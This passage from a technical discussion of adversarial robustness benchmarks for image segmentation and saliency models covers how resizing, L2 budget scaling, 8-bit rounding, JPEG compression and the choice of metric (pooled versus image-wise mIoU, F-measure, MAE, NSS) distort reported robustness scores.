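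Resizing can also push a perturbation over its budget. Cubic interpolation uses some negative weights, so its output can fall outside the range of its inputs. Halfway between two source pixels, a common version weights the four nearest pixels by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Changes of −8, +8, +8 and −8 then give +10, and in two dimensions the result can reach 12.5. A benchmark that resizes images after perturbing them should check the final images against the budget again.

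None of this protects a model from an attacker who knows about the resizing. Such an attacker treats the resize step R as the first layer of the network f and maximises

$$L\big(f(R(x+\delta)),\, y\big), \qquad \text{with gradient } R^{\top} g$$

where g is the gradient at the small image and Rᵀ passes it back to the source pixels. With 2 × 2 averaging, each source pixel gets a quarter of its block's gradient. If g is −0.4 at some pixel, all four source pixels have a gradient of −0.1. FGSM lowers all four by 8, and their average also falls by 8.

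So this kind of averaging does not weaken an L-infinity attack. Any change of up to 8 on the small image can be produced by making the same change to every pixel in the corresponding block of the large one. Pixels near black or white are a small exception, because clipping can reduce their changes. If a benchmark finds models much more robust when it perturbs the originals, its attack probably ignored the resizing.

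The attack code needs a differentiable resize to compute gradients for the full-size image. If it resizes with an ordinary image library before calling the network, the gradient stops at the small image. However, R is a fixed linear operation, so the attacker can apply Rᵀ to that gradient separately. Nearest-neighbour resizing helps an attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels. Only 16% of the ImgSal pixels reach the network, and the gradient is zero at all the others, so the attacker knows which ones to leave unchanged.

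### Small objects get smaller

A 60 × 60 object in the ImgSal photograph becomes 21 pixels wide and 28 high. It still covers 1.2% of the image, but it is no longer square and contains 588 pixels instead of 3,600. Padding the photograph to a square first would keep the object's shape but make it even smaller, at 21 × 21 pixels.

Each boundary error also lowers IoU more on the coarser grid. A mask that is one pixel too small on every side has an IoU of 58²/60², or 93%, on the original object and (19 × 26)/(21 × 28), or 84%, on the small version.

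Small objects are also the easiest for attacks to erase. Halmosi and colleagues show this with two photographs of birds, in which their attacks removed the small birds from the predicted masks completely but left more of the large bird. This compares different birds, so it doesn't prove that shrinking a photograph makes the same bird easier to erase. But it is a good reason to be careful with 224 × 224 copies of the snowy plover photographs, where some birds are already small in the original frame.

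### Resizing the masks

A segmentation mask stores class numbers, and averaging them makes no sense. In Pascal VOC, a car is class 7 and a person is class 15, so averaging would turn a pixel halfway between them into class 11, a dining table. Class masks therefore need nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies an existing label.

Saliency masks contain only zeros and ones, so averaging them gives the fraction of each new pixel that the object covers. The benchmark's builders then have to either keep these fractions or apply a threshold. If a mask is shrunk by a factor of three, a bird's leg one pixel wide covers a third of each new pixel it crosses. A threshold of 0.5 deletes the leg, and a threshold just above 0 makes it three times as wide relative to the bird. If the benchmark keeps the fractions, a detector that outputs only zeros and ones can't match the mask exactly.

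All of this is avoidable by leaving the mask alone, enlarging the model's prediction and scoring at the original size. The score then includes the detail that the small input lost. Suppose the image shrinks by a factor of four and a 10 × 10 object starts at the corner of a block, so that it covers 2.5 × 2.5 of the new pixels. Counting half-covered pixels as object gives a small mask of 8 pixels, or 128 at the original size. Of these, 96 lie on the object, so the IoU is

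$$\frac{96}{128 + 100 - 96} = 73\%$$

A model that reproduces the small mask perfectly would score 100% at the reduced size and 73% at the original size. For a 90 × 90 object in the same position, the score at the original size would be 96%. Enlarging the predicted probabilities before choosing the labels usually recovers some of the lost outline.

The better size for scoring depends on the use. Scoring at the original size is closer to what a user of the masks gets, and it allows comparisons between models with different input sizes. Scoring at the reduced size separates the network's performance from the effects of resizing. The clean and attacked scores have to use the same size, because otherwise the loss from resizing is counted as a loss from the attack.

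### The same L2 budget at different resolutions

An L2 budget allows less change per value as images grow. With N values in the image, the typical (root-mean-square) change is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The attack library torchattacks has a default L2 budget of 1.0 for PGD, on images with values from 0 to 1. That default is the same for every image size:

| Colour image | Number of values | Typical change at an L2 budget of 1.0 (grey levels) | L2 norm when every value changes by 8/255 |
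| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.66 | 12.2 |
| 512 × 512 | 786,432 | 0.29 | 27.8 |
| 1024 × 512 | 1,572,864 | 0.20 | 39.3 |
| 2048 × 1024 | 6,291,456 | 0.10 | 78.7 |

The default is over half the L2 norm of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value at 32 × 32 pixels, but only about an eightieth of that norm at 2048 × 1024.

An L2 budget has to grow in proportion to √N to allow the same change at a higher resolution, where N is the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel. For example, repeating every pixel of an image and its perturbation in a 2 × 2 block doubles both sides and leaves the picture the same, but it doubles the perturbation's L2 norm, so the budget has to double too. RobustBench's budget of 0.5 for 32 × 32 images corresponds to 8.0 at 512 × 512, because √(786,432/3,072) is 16.

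### Why models look more robust under SemSegBench's L2 attacks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that segmentation models seem slightly more robust to L2 attacks than to L-infinity attacks, which make almost all of them fail. SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones keep some of their performance. The paper also reports that clean performance correlates strongly with performance under L2 attacks. Its L2 attacks use ε = 64, a step size of 0.1 and 20 iterations.

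The paper doesn't give a scale for the 64, and the captions for its ADE20K and Pascal VOC results list an L2 budget of 8/255 instead. At 512 × 512 pixels, the possible readings are very far apart:

| Reading | L2 budget on the 0–1 scale | Typical change (grey levels) | Compared with changing every value by 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64/255 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 111 times smaller |
| 64 on the 0–1 scale | 64 | 18 | 2.3 times larger |
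| 8/255, as in the captions | 0.03 | 0.009 | 887 times smaller |

The L2 budget of 64 most likely means 64/255, or about 0.25. SemSegBench's sample configuration for L-infinity attacks has "epsilon=8" for 8/255 next to a step of 0.01, so the budget is in grey levels and the step is on the 0–1 scale. The L2 step size also fits this reading, because 20 steps of length 0.1 in standard L2 PGD cover a distance of at most 2, which is more than enough for a budget of 0.25 but far too little for one of 64.

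The results are also evidence against an L2 budget of 64 on the 0–1 scale. A budget that large would include every perturbation allowed by the L-infinity budget of 8/255, since none of those has an L2 norm above 27.8. Worst-case scores under L2 would then be no higher than under L-infinity, so higher measured scores would mean that the attack had failed.

Some doubt remains because SemSegBench took the setting from the CosPGD study, which states that image values usually run from 0 to 1. That range would fit either 64/255 or 64. The CosPGD package doesn't fix a scale either, since users supply both the budget and the limits for pixel values.

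If the L2 budget is 64/255, the L2 attack is much smaller than the L-infinity attack. The L-infinity attacker can change all 786,432 values by 8 grey levels, while the L2 attacker can change only 64 values by that much, or about 21 pixels. We would therefore expect the models to look more robust to the L2 attack. The result is weak evidence that they resist L2 perturbations better, because an attack at a comparable L2 budget might well reduce their scores to zero too.

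A small budget could also produce much of the correlation with clean performance, because as ε approaches zero, the scores under attack approach the clean scores and the correlation approaches 1. Running the L2 attacks at several budgets, for example 0.25, 1, 4 and 16, would show whether the large SegFormer and InternImage models keep their lead under stronger attacks.

Two smaller problems affect comparisons between models. SemSegBench evaluated some Cityscapes models at two crop sizes, 512 × 512 and 512 × 1024. If it attacked these crops with the same L2 budget, the typical change per pixel was 1.4 times smaller on the larger ones. The benchmark ran only PGD on Mask2Former, because that model's implementation doesn't provide a loss for each pixel. Mask2Former's lowest score therefore comes from one attack instead of the three used on the other models.

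### Image sizes in published evaluations

Studies of the same robust models prepare their images differently. Halmosi and colleagues compare their own procedure with those of three other groups:

| Study | Preparation of the images | Area that the attack covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halmosi and colleagues, Pascal VOC | Longer side scaled to 512 pixels | Whole image |
| Halmosi and colleagues, Cityscapes | Scaled to 1024 × 512 | Whole image |
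| Croce, Singh and Hein, Pascal VOC | Scaled to 512 × 512, then cropped to the central 473 × 473 | The crop |
| Xu and colleagues (DDC-AT); Gu and colleagues (SegPGD) | Divided into overlapping tiles | Each tile |

Even the first row is uncertain, because Halmosi and colleagues give 512 pixels for the longer side in their main text but for the shorter side in their supplement. For a 500 × 375 photograph, the first reading gives 512 × 384 pixels and the second gives 683 × 512, almost 1.8 times as many pixels.

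Scaling to 512 × 512 stretches that photograph by a third in height relative to its width. The central crop then removes about 15% of the area, which drops objects at the edge from the test and gives more weight to objects in the middle.

When each tile is perturbed separately, a pixel in an overlap can have two different values in the same evaluation, which no single image file could reproduce. The evaluation then averages the predictions of overlapping tiles, which helps the model. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4 in one tile and 0.7 in the other, the average is 0.55, and the pixel counts as correct although one of the attacks succeeded. Attacking the whole image, with the averaging included in the gradient, would avoid both problems.

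Xu et al. and Gu et al. also run the model on a mirrored copy of each clean image and average the two predictions, but they don't do this for attacked images. Halmosi et al. found that mirroring raises clean scores rather significantly, so part of the reported drop under attack comes from the inflated clean score.

Because of these differences, the scores that Halmosi and colleagues report don't match the published ones. They could reproduce the published values by using the original procedures, some details of which were only in the code. The clean scores, measured before any attack, show roughly how large the effect is. For a normally trained PSPNet and the DDC-AT version on Pascal VOC, SemSegBench lists mIoU scores of 76.90 and 75.98. On what appear to be the same two networks, Halmosi and colleagues measured a pooled mIoU of 68.87 and 67.53. Their scores are about 8 points lower, but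 the order of the two networks is the same.

The effect on attacked scores is harder to isolate because the groups also used attacks of very different strengths. Anyone who compares a robust score from one paper with a clean score from another can easily mistake a difference in image preparation for a difference in robustness.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Attack code normally works with decimal values. The FGSM function in the Segmentation Robustness Framework, a library for attacks on segmentation models, adds the perturbation, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and returns it without rounding. An ordinary image file has only 256 levels per channel, so a stored suite has to convert these values to whole numbers. Programs do this by rounding to the nearest level or by cutting off the decimals. For a pixel value of 100:

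| Change from the attack | Value before saving | After rounding | After cutting off decimals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.25 | 100.25 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.25 | 99.75 | 100 | 99 |
| +7.65 | 107.65 | 108 | 107 |
| −7.65 | 92.35 | 92 | 92 |

A budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 grey levels. Many papers treat 0.03 and 8/255 as the same budget, and they are the same after rounding.

Rounding removes an FGSM perturbation of 0.25 grey levels, but truncating the decimals makes it stronger. Changes of +0.25 and −0.25 become 0 and −1, which is the same pattern with an amplitude of half a grey level, on an image half a grey level darker. Truncating can also lower a pixel by one level when floating-point error turns 108 into 107.99999.

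Rounding doesn't change an FGSM perturbation of a whole number of grey levels if the source image also has whole-number values, which a resized image doesn't have until it is rounded. PGD perturbations contain many fractional values, but the rounding error is at most half a level, which is small compared with a budget of 8 levels.

Attacks can do great damage even with a budget of only a few 8-bit pixel levels. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the smallest SegFormer on ADE20K with a budget of 2/255, and 20 iterations of CosPGD reduced its mIoU to 1.87. Their algorithm doesn't appear to round the images to 8 bits, but an attacker could include rounding in the attack and keep only the perturbations that still work afterwards.

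Rounding to 8 bits erases perturbations smaller than half a grey level. Normally trained models can already fail at budgets that small, as the ALMAProx attack on a street scene showed, so an 8-bit suite can't measure the budget at which they start to fail. Measuring that would require storing decimal values. The missing budgets don't matter if the threat is an attacker who delivers an ordinary image file.

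Rounding does even more damage to perturbations under the likely L2 budget of SemSegBench. Any value that still differs after rounding differs by at least one grey level, so a saved perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 64 grey levels can change no more than 64², or 4,096, of the 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 image. A perturbation spread evenly over the whole image would change each value by only about 0.07 grey levels, and rounding would remove it entirely.

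### JPEG compression

JPEG removes detail that people barely notice, which includes much of what an attack adds. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step sizes range from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for some fine ones.

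Suppose FGSM changes every pixel of a greyscale image by 8, with unrelated signs. The strength of each wave pattern then also changes by about 8. Where JPEG rounds that strength in steps of 10, the change usually survives because it moves the rounded value to the next multiple. Where the step is 100, the change usually disappears. At a budget of 2, most changes are lost even where the step is 10. At quality 95, the steps are only about 1 to 12, so a perturbation of 8 passes through almost unchanged. In colour images, JPEG often also averages colour over neighbouring pixels, which weakens perturbations that alter colour more than brightness.

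Compression does not reliably protect against attacks with large perturbation budgets. In the ROSA study, DSS scored low even with JPEG compression. An attacker who expects compression can make the attack more effective by concentrating on coarse patterns.

Storing a suite as JPEG has the further disadvantage that compression changes the photograph as well as the perturbation, and can move individual values by more than the attack's budget. A lossless format such as PNG keeps the rounded values exactly. If the suite has to use JPEG, its clean baseline should be the same photographs without the perturbation, resized and compressed in the same way.

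## Scoring a perturbed image

Scoring a model's output on a perturbed image against the original photograph's annotations is fair only if those annotations are still correct. Segmentation annotations remain correct under a small L-infinity budget. Saliency annotations may not, because they record what people notice, and a perturbation may change that.

### Where people look in a transformed image

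Che, Borji and colleagues (2019) tested this with an eye tracker in *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?* They took 100 pictures from CAT2000, a fixation dataset, and made 18 transformed versions of each, which came to 1,900 images with the originals. Forty people viewed images for four seconds each. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2018) explain that each person saw only four or five of the 19 conditions, to limit the effect of remembering a picture from another version. Ten people viewed each image.

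The table lists some of the conditions. The second column shows whether the researchers classed each transformation as preserving the original gaze map. The third shows how well viewers' fixations predict each other's, measured by NSS, a fixation score where higher is better.

| Transformation | Original gaze map still holds? | Agreement between viewers (NSS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 3.44 |
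| Mirroring | yes | 3.36 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | yes | 3.03 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | not sorted | 3.03 |
| JPEG at quality 5 | yes | 2.92 |
| Strip of 200 pixels cut from the top | no | 2.64 |
| Motion blur over 35 pixels | no | 2.59 |
| Rotation by 135° | no | 2.10 |

Che and colleagues turned the gaze maps for mirrored and rotated pictures back to the original orientation before comparing them, so the remaining differences are in where people looked. A benchmark that rotates its photographs therefore can't get correct fixation maps by rotating the original ones, although this method works for segmentation masks.

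A noise variance of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is a standard deviation of 81 grey levels before clipping, compared with 30 for the Gaussian noise in the Olague suite. If gaze mostly stays the same under the stronger noise, a stored suite's original annotations are probably still valid under the weaker noise. The exception is pictures with one dominant object on a complicated background, where Che and colleagues found that strong noise drew attention away from the object.

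FGSM at the suite's largest budget changes nearly every value by 64 grey levels, which is also less than 81. But the pattern isn't random and may contain visible shapes. The eye-tracking study included no adversarial images. Borji and colleagues kept their perturbations of fixation models below 0.07 on the 0–1 scale, about 18 grey levels, and consider them too subtle for an observer to notice. Keeping the original gaze maps is reasonable at that size, but it assumes that gaze doesn't change, which nobody checked with an eye tracker.

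Masks for salient object detection should be more stable than gaze maps, because a shift of gaze within an object leaves its mask the same. The mask changes only when gaze shifts to another object, as happened in some of the rotated pictures with several objects.

A benchmark for fixation models has to specify which gaze map it uses. Che and colleagues call a model *immune* to a distortion if it still predicts where people looked in the original image, and *robust* if it predicts where they look in the distorted one. Most models scored higher against the original gaze, so a benchmark that keeps its old fixation maps will usually overstate how well models predict where people look in the distorted images. One likely reason is that viewers agreed with each other most on the originals, which makes those maps easier to predict.

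### A plain patch as a control

None of the 18 transformations adds a new object to the scene, so the study provides no evidence about patches. A patch can cover the annotated object, in which case a model that correctly leaves the covered pixels out of its mask loses points. A patch can also be the most striking thing in the picture, as a bright square on a beach probably would be, and a good detector should then mark it even though the annotation does not.

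A plain patch of the same size in the same place, the control missing from the Olague suite, separates these effects from the attack itself. If s is the score, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$s_{clean} - s_{adv} = (s_{clean} - s_{plain}) + (s_{plain} - s_{adv})$$

Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on the clean images, 0.70 with plain patches and 0.60 with adversarial ones. Of the 0.30 loss, 0.20 would come from having any patch in the picture and 0.10 from the adversarial pattern. This comparison requires the plain and adversarial patches to be in the same position in each image, so the benchmark's makers need to record the positions.

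A flat grey square may attract less attention than a colourful patch, so it is an imperfect control. Shuffling the adversarial patch's pixels gives a second control that keeps the colours but destroys the pattern. For segmentation, scoring only the pixels outside the patch avoids the problem of how to label the pixels under it. The patch still removes context, though, since a car with its wheels covered is harder to recognise from what remains.

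### Scores for salient object masks

Let S be the predicted map, with values from 0 to 1, and G the true mask of zeros and ones. The mean absolute error of a W × H image is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j} |G_{ij} - S_{ij}|$$

The F-measure needs a yes-or-no mask, so the evaluator applies a threshold to S and counts true positives (TP, object pixels marked as salient), false positives (FP, background pixels marked as salient) and false negatives (FN, object pixels left out):

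$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

P is precision and R is recall. The usual weight, β² = 0.3, favours precision. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F of 0.81, while swapping the two values gives 0.65. An attack that makes a detector mark too much therefore lowers F more than one that makes it miss part of the object.

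Wang and colleagues describe two common ways to choose the threshold. The adaptive method sets it to twice the map's mean value. This fails on very large objects because a mean above 0.5 puts the threshold above 1, so no pixels pass unless the code caps it. The other method tries every threshold from 0 to 255 and reports the maximal F-measure. Some papers use the first method and some the second, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason scores don't match across publications.

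The S-measure compares structure instead of single pixels:

$$S_\alpha = \alpha S_o + (1-\alpha) S_r, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The object part, S_o, looks at the average m and the standard deviation σ of the predicted values on the object, and combines them as

$$O = \frac{2m}{m^2 + 1 + \sigma}$$

It does the same for the background with the map inverted and weights the two results by area. The region part, S_r, splits both maps into four rectangles at the centre of the true object and compares each matching pair by structural similarity. This standard measure is based on the means, variation and correlation of two image regions.

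These scores can disagree completely about which damage is worst. Take a 224 × 224 image with a 60 × 60 object in the centre, and a detector that marks it perfectly before the attack:

| Prediction after the attack | MAE | F at a threshold of 0.5 | Maximal F | S-measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object dimmed from 1 to 0.3 | 0.050 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Object erased | 0.072 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
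| Object kept, 70 × 70 patch in a corner also marked | 0.098 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The last row has the worst MAE, although a person might also mark a conspicuous patch as salient. Dimming the object does not lower maximal F. An erased object still scores 0.09 because the lowest threshold marks the whole image as salient. The adaptive threshold would also give the dimmed object a perfect score, because the mean of the map falls along with the object's values.

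The maximal F-measure has another drawback in a robustness test. It is computed at the threshold that scores best against the true masks, and that threshold can differ between clean and attacked images. Users of a detector have to set the threshold in advance, so choosing it on clean images and keeping it for the attacked ones gives a more realistic score.

MAE is almost useless for small objects. If an attack erases a bird of 21 × 21 pixels from the predicted map of a 224 × 224 image, the MAE is only 0.009. The lowest average MAE that Wang and colleagues list for any detector on any of six datasets is 0.030, so a blank map would seem to beat the best detectors. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting MAE together with the maximal F-measure and the S-measure.

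### Scores for fixation maps

For fixation models, the evaluator turns the recorded gaze points into a human heat map by blurring them, usually with a Gaussian as wide as one degree of the viewer's visual field, or 57 pixels in the study by Che and colleagues. The correlation coefficient (CC) is the Pearson correlation between the predicted map M and the human map Q over all pixels:

$$CC = \frac{\text{cov}(M, Q)}{\sigma_M\, \sigma_Q}$$

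Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) works with the N gaze points x₁ to x_N themselves:

$$NSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M(x_i) - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}$$

Each term is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted value at a gaze point exceeds the map's mean. Suppose the map has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and its values at three gaze points are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The terms are 4, 2 and 0, and the NSS is 2. An attack then adds a false hot spot elsewhere, which raises the mean to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 0.25 but doesn't change the values at the three points. The terms become 2.2, 1.0 and −0.2, and the NSS drops to 1. Dimming the whole map changes neither NSS nor CC.

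Agreement between viewers sets a practical ceiling for NSS, and that ceiling falls as the image gets worse. Noise of variance 0.1 lowers it from 3.44 to 3.03. If a model's NSS falls from 2.0 on the original images to 1.8 under this noise, its score drops by 10%, but its share of the ceiling barely changes, from 58% (2.0/3.44) to 59% (1.8/3.03). The model predicts the average viewer as well as before, and its score drops because viewers agree less about where to look.

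Rankings also depend on the score. Che and colleagues found that two versions of the CovSal model came last by shuffled AUC, a score that penalises models for always favouring the centre of the picture. They recommend combining several scores, because none was accurate for every transformation.

### Pixel accuracy and two kinds of mIoU

Pixel accuracy, the simplest segmentation score, is the share of pixels with the right label. Mean IoU needs a decision about the order of averaging, which papers often leave out. Halmosi and colleagues write the usual version, pooled mIoU, as

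$$\text{CmIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn} + FP_{cn} + FN_{cn})}$$

Here c runs over the C classes and n over the N images. The counts are the same as for saliency, taken separately for each class. Image-wise mIoU divides first and averages afterwards:

$$\text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn} + FP_{cn} + FN_{cn}}$$

The pooled version gives a large object more weight than a small one of the same class, because the large object contributes more pixels to the sums, while the image-wise version weights every image equally.

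Suppose a test set has two photographs of 100,000 pixels each, one with a bird of 40,000 pixels and the other with a bird of 400. A model labels both perfectly until an attack makes it label the small bird as background, with no other changes. The IoU pooled over both images is then 40,000/40,400, or 99.0%, for the bird and 159,600/160,000, or 99.75%, for the background. When each image is scored separately, the first still scores 100%, but the second scores 0% for the bird and 99.6% for the background, which averages 49.8%.

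| Score (%) | Before | After the small bird disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel accuracy | 100 | 99.8 |
| Pooled mIoU | 100 | 99.4 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 100 | 74.9 |
| Pooled IoU, bird only | 100 | 99.0 |
| Image-wise IoU, bird only | 100 | 50.0 |

The attack made the model miss one of two birds, but only the last row shows a loss of half. Even image-wise scores can fail to show such a loss. If both birds had been in the same photograph, the IoU for "bird" would have stayed at 99.0% by either method.

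### Classes that are absent from an image

Most photographs in Pascal VOC contain only a few of its 21 classes. For a class that is in neither the annotation nor the prediction, the image-wise formula gives 0/0. There are three possible rules, and for the photograph with the small bird they lead to very different scores:

| Rule for absent classes | Perfect prediction | Bird erased |
| --- | --- | --- |
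| Leave them out of the average | 100 | 49.8 |
| Count them as 0 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Count them as 100 | 100 | 95.2 |

Halmosi and colleagues don't say how they score absent classes, but their results rule out two of the three options. If absent classes counted as 0, their clean scores of around 70 on Pascal VOC would be impossible. If absent classes counted as 100, no model could score 0.00 under attack unless it predicted every class in nearly every photograph. They must leave absent classes out, at least when the model doesn't predict them.

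How the score treats an absent class that the model does predict matters just as much. Suppose a picture has two annotated classes and no cows, and the prediction is right except for a few stray pixels of "cow". The IoU for "cow" is 0, and including it in the average lowers the image's score from 100 to about 67. Stray pixels from three absent classes lower it to about 40, while the pooled score hardly changes. Averaging only over the annotated classes avoids this, because a stray pixel then counts only as an error for the class it replaced.

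Pooled mIoU has the same gap if a class is missing from the entire test set, which can happen when a benchmark draws a small sample from a large dataset.

### Large objects kept and small ones lost

The choice between the two averages changes which robust model looks best. These are scores on Pascal VOC before and after the ten-attack set:

| Model | Pooled, clean | Pooled, attacked | Image-wise, clean | Image-wise, attacked |
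| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples | 23.27 | 5.88 | 36.10 | 13.31 |
| Croce, Singh and Hein, smaller model | 72.09 | 32.79 | 74.07 | 13.20 |
| Croce, Singh and Hein, larger model | 73.53 | 32.66 | 75.11 | 12.89 |

Under attack, the two models of Croce, Singh and Hein score more than five times as high as the PSPNet on pooled mIoU, but all three models score about equally badly on image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues call the two models SEA-AT, although the training used PGD, not the SEA attacks. They conclude that these models stay accurate on large objects at the expense of small ones, such as the birds in their example photographs.

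The effect is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Under the mildest attack, the smaller SEA-AT model had a pixel accuracy of 92.37% and a pooled mIoU of 69.07, both close to the clean values of 92.75% and 72.09. Its image-wise mIoU under the same attack was only 20.02. A photograph with one object class and an intact background scores about 50 even if the model misses the object entirely, so an average of 20 requires a typical photograph to have several classes with an IoU of 0. Stray pixels predicted as absent classes could cause this, as could a difference in how the evaluation scored clean and attacked images.

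A network of the same architecture trained without adversarial training shows the same ordering, scoring 16.96 pooled and 9.27 image-wise under one of the weaker attacks. Halmosi and colleagues have published their code, so others could repeat the calculation with only the annotated classes to see how much of the drop comes from lost objects.

A more direct test would sort the objects by area and report the drop in score for each size group. It needs a clean baseline for each group, since small objects are harder even without an attack. Wang and colleagues measured a maximal F-measure of 0.763 for PiCANet on unperturbed photographs where the salient object covered less than a tenth of the image, and 0.889 where it covered more than half.

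### The weight of the background

A program that labels every pixel "background" has a pixel accuracy of 74% on Pascal VOC, because 74% of the validation pixels are background. Its pooled mIoU is about 3.5, because 20 of the 21 classes score 0. Its image-wise mIoU is roughly 37 for photographs with a single object class, because the average then covers only two classes, one of which is the background. The PSPNet in the last table does no better, with a clean image-wise mIoU of 36.10.

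Halmosi and colleagues recomputed the scores without the pixels annotated as background. These are the pixel accuracies for two models:

| Model | Clean, with background | Clean, without | Attacked, with background | Attacked, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSPNet trained only on PGD examples | 79.26 | 40.59 | 39.25 | 8.15 |
| Croce, Singh and Hein, smaller model | 92.75 | 86.39 | 71.84 | 52.99 |

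Under attack, the PSPNet classifies only 8.15% of object pixels correctly, although objects are what a user wants the model to find. Its overall robust accuracy is higher, at 39.25%, because most of the pixels it still gets right are background. The model of Croce, Singh and Hein classifies more than half of the object pixels correctly, so its robustness doesn't come only from the background.

Leaving out the background can also inflate a model's score. The pooled mIoU of the same model under attack rises from 32.79 to 43.14 without it, because errors on background pixels are no longer counted. If a model covers a 100-pixel bird with a 150-pixel blob, its IoU for "bird" is 67% with the background included and 100% without. An attack that makes objects swell would go unnoticed, so the score without background can supplement the full score but not replace it.

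The image-wise scores without background need more caution. For a normally trained PSPNet on clean images, leaving out the background lowers the image-wise mIoU from 70.70 to 43.41 but raises the pooled score from 68.87 to 78.84. The image-wise score is then about half the expected value, which would happen if the code still counted "background" as a class with an IoU of 0.

Cityscapes has no comparable background class. Its "void" label covers pixels outside the 19 classes, and Halmosi and colleagues exclude these pixels from training and from most attacks. Pixel accuracy therefore measures somewhat different things on the two datasets.

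### Why SemSegBench uses a single score

For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* records mIoU, pixel accuracy and mean class accuracy, which is the share of correctly labelled pixels in each class, averaged over the classes. It finds that the three are strongly correlated and uses only mIoU in its two summary measures, one for attacks and one for corruptions.

This doesn't contradict Halmosi and colleagues, because SemSegBench didn't compare pooled with image-wise scores. It runs on mmsegmentation, a widely used code library that by default adds up pixel counts over the whole dataset before calculating any of the three scores. In the example with the two birds, the attack leaves a pixel accuracy of 99.8%, a mean class accuracy of 99.5% and a pooled mIoU of 99.4%. These scores are nearly identical, and they barely reflect the loss of the small bird, which lowers the image-wise mIoU to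 74.9%.

How closely two scores correlate also depends on which models are compared. If most models fail completely under attack, they score near zero on everything, and almost any two scores will correlate. The large disagreement between pooled and image-wise mIoU appears among models that keep some robustness, and SemSegBench has few of those. Adding the image-wise score to such a benchmark requires no extra attacks if the evaluation code saves each image's pixel counts before summing them.

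## Comparing robustness across datasets

Pooled and image-wise mIoU can give very different scores for the same predictions, so anyone comparing two datasets first has to check that both scores use the same kind of average. Even then, a lower score under attack on dataset B than on dataset A may have little to do with robustness, because the model may already score lower on B without an attack, and the datasets differ in much more than their images.

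### What changes along with the dataset

One difference is the number of classes. If C classes cover equal areas and a model guesses at random, its expected IoU for each class is about 1/(2C − 1). That is 2.7% for the 19 classes of Cityscapes and 0.3% for the 150 of ADE20K, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score on either. Similar classes affect the comparison more. ADE20K has separate classes for buildings, houses and skyscrapers, so an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes a prediction from house to building. Cityscapes labels both as "building", so the same confusion doesn't lower the score. Merging such classes before scoring the attacked predictions would show how much of the drop in IoU comes from confusion between them.

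Small objects and small images also lower scores, for the reasons given in the sections on scoring and resizing. Inaccurate labels do too. If annotators trace every outline one pixel too far out, a perfect mask of a 60 × 60 object has an IoU of 3,600/3,844, or 94%, and a perfect mask of a 20 × 20 object has an IoU of 400/484, or 83%. The lowest possible score is still zero, so a model that fails completely under attack loses at most 83 points on the small objects and 94 on the large ones.

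The largest difference between datasets may be the models' training. A PSPNet for ADE20K and a PSPNet for Cityscapes have the same design with different weights. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists 20,210 training images for ADE20K, 2,975 for Cityscapes and 10,582 for the usual extended version of Pascal VOC. If the Cityscapes network is less robust, the cause could be the street scenes, the smaller training set or the training settings.

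If a model scores lower under attack on dataset B than on dataset A, that is good evidence that it is less robust on B, provided that the same weights were tested on both datasets, the clean scores were about the same, the attacks were equally strong, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Empty masks and base rates

For saliency, the share of the image that the object fills (the base rate) can change a score tenfold without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose an attack makes a detector return an empty map, with zeros everywhere:

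| Object's share of the image | MAE | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | Maximal F-measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 |

The detector has failed completely in both rows. Its MAE looks excellent on the small objects and ten times worse on the large ones, but its maximal F-measure looks nine times better on the large ones because precision at the lowest threshold equals the base rate.

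*Deep Saliency with Encoded Low level Distance Map and High Level Features* (2016) explains that researchers report MAE because the F-measure gives no credit for background that a model correctly leaves unmarked, which can be unfair to methods that get the background right and miss the object. But a detector that returns an empty map under attack also gets the background right and misses the object, so it scores well on MAE.

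Dividing a detector's MAE by that of the empty map makes datasets easier to compare. If objects fill 3% of the image, the empty map's MAE is 0.03, so a detector with an MAE of 0.02 has removed only a third of that error. If objects fill 30% of the image, a detector with an MAE of 0.06 has removed 80% of the empty map's error, even though its MAE is higher.

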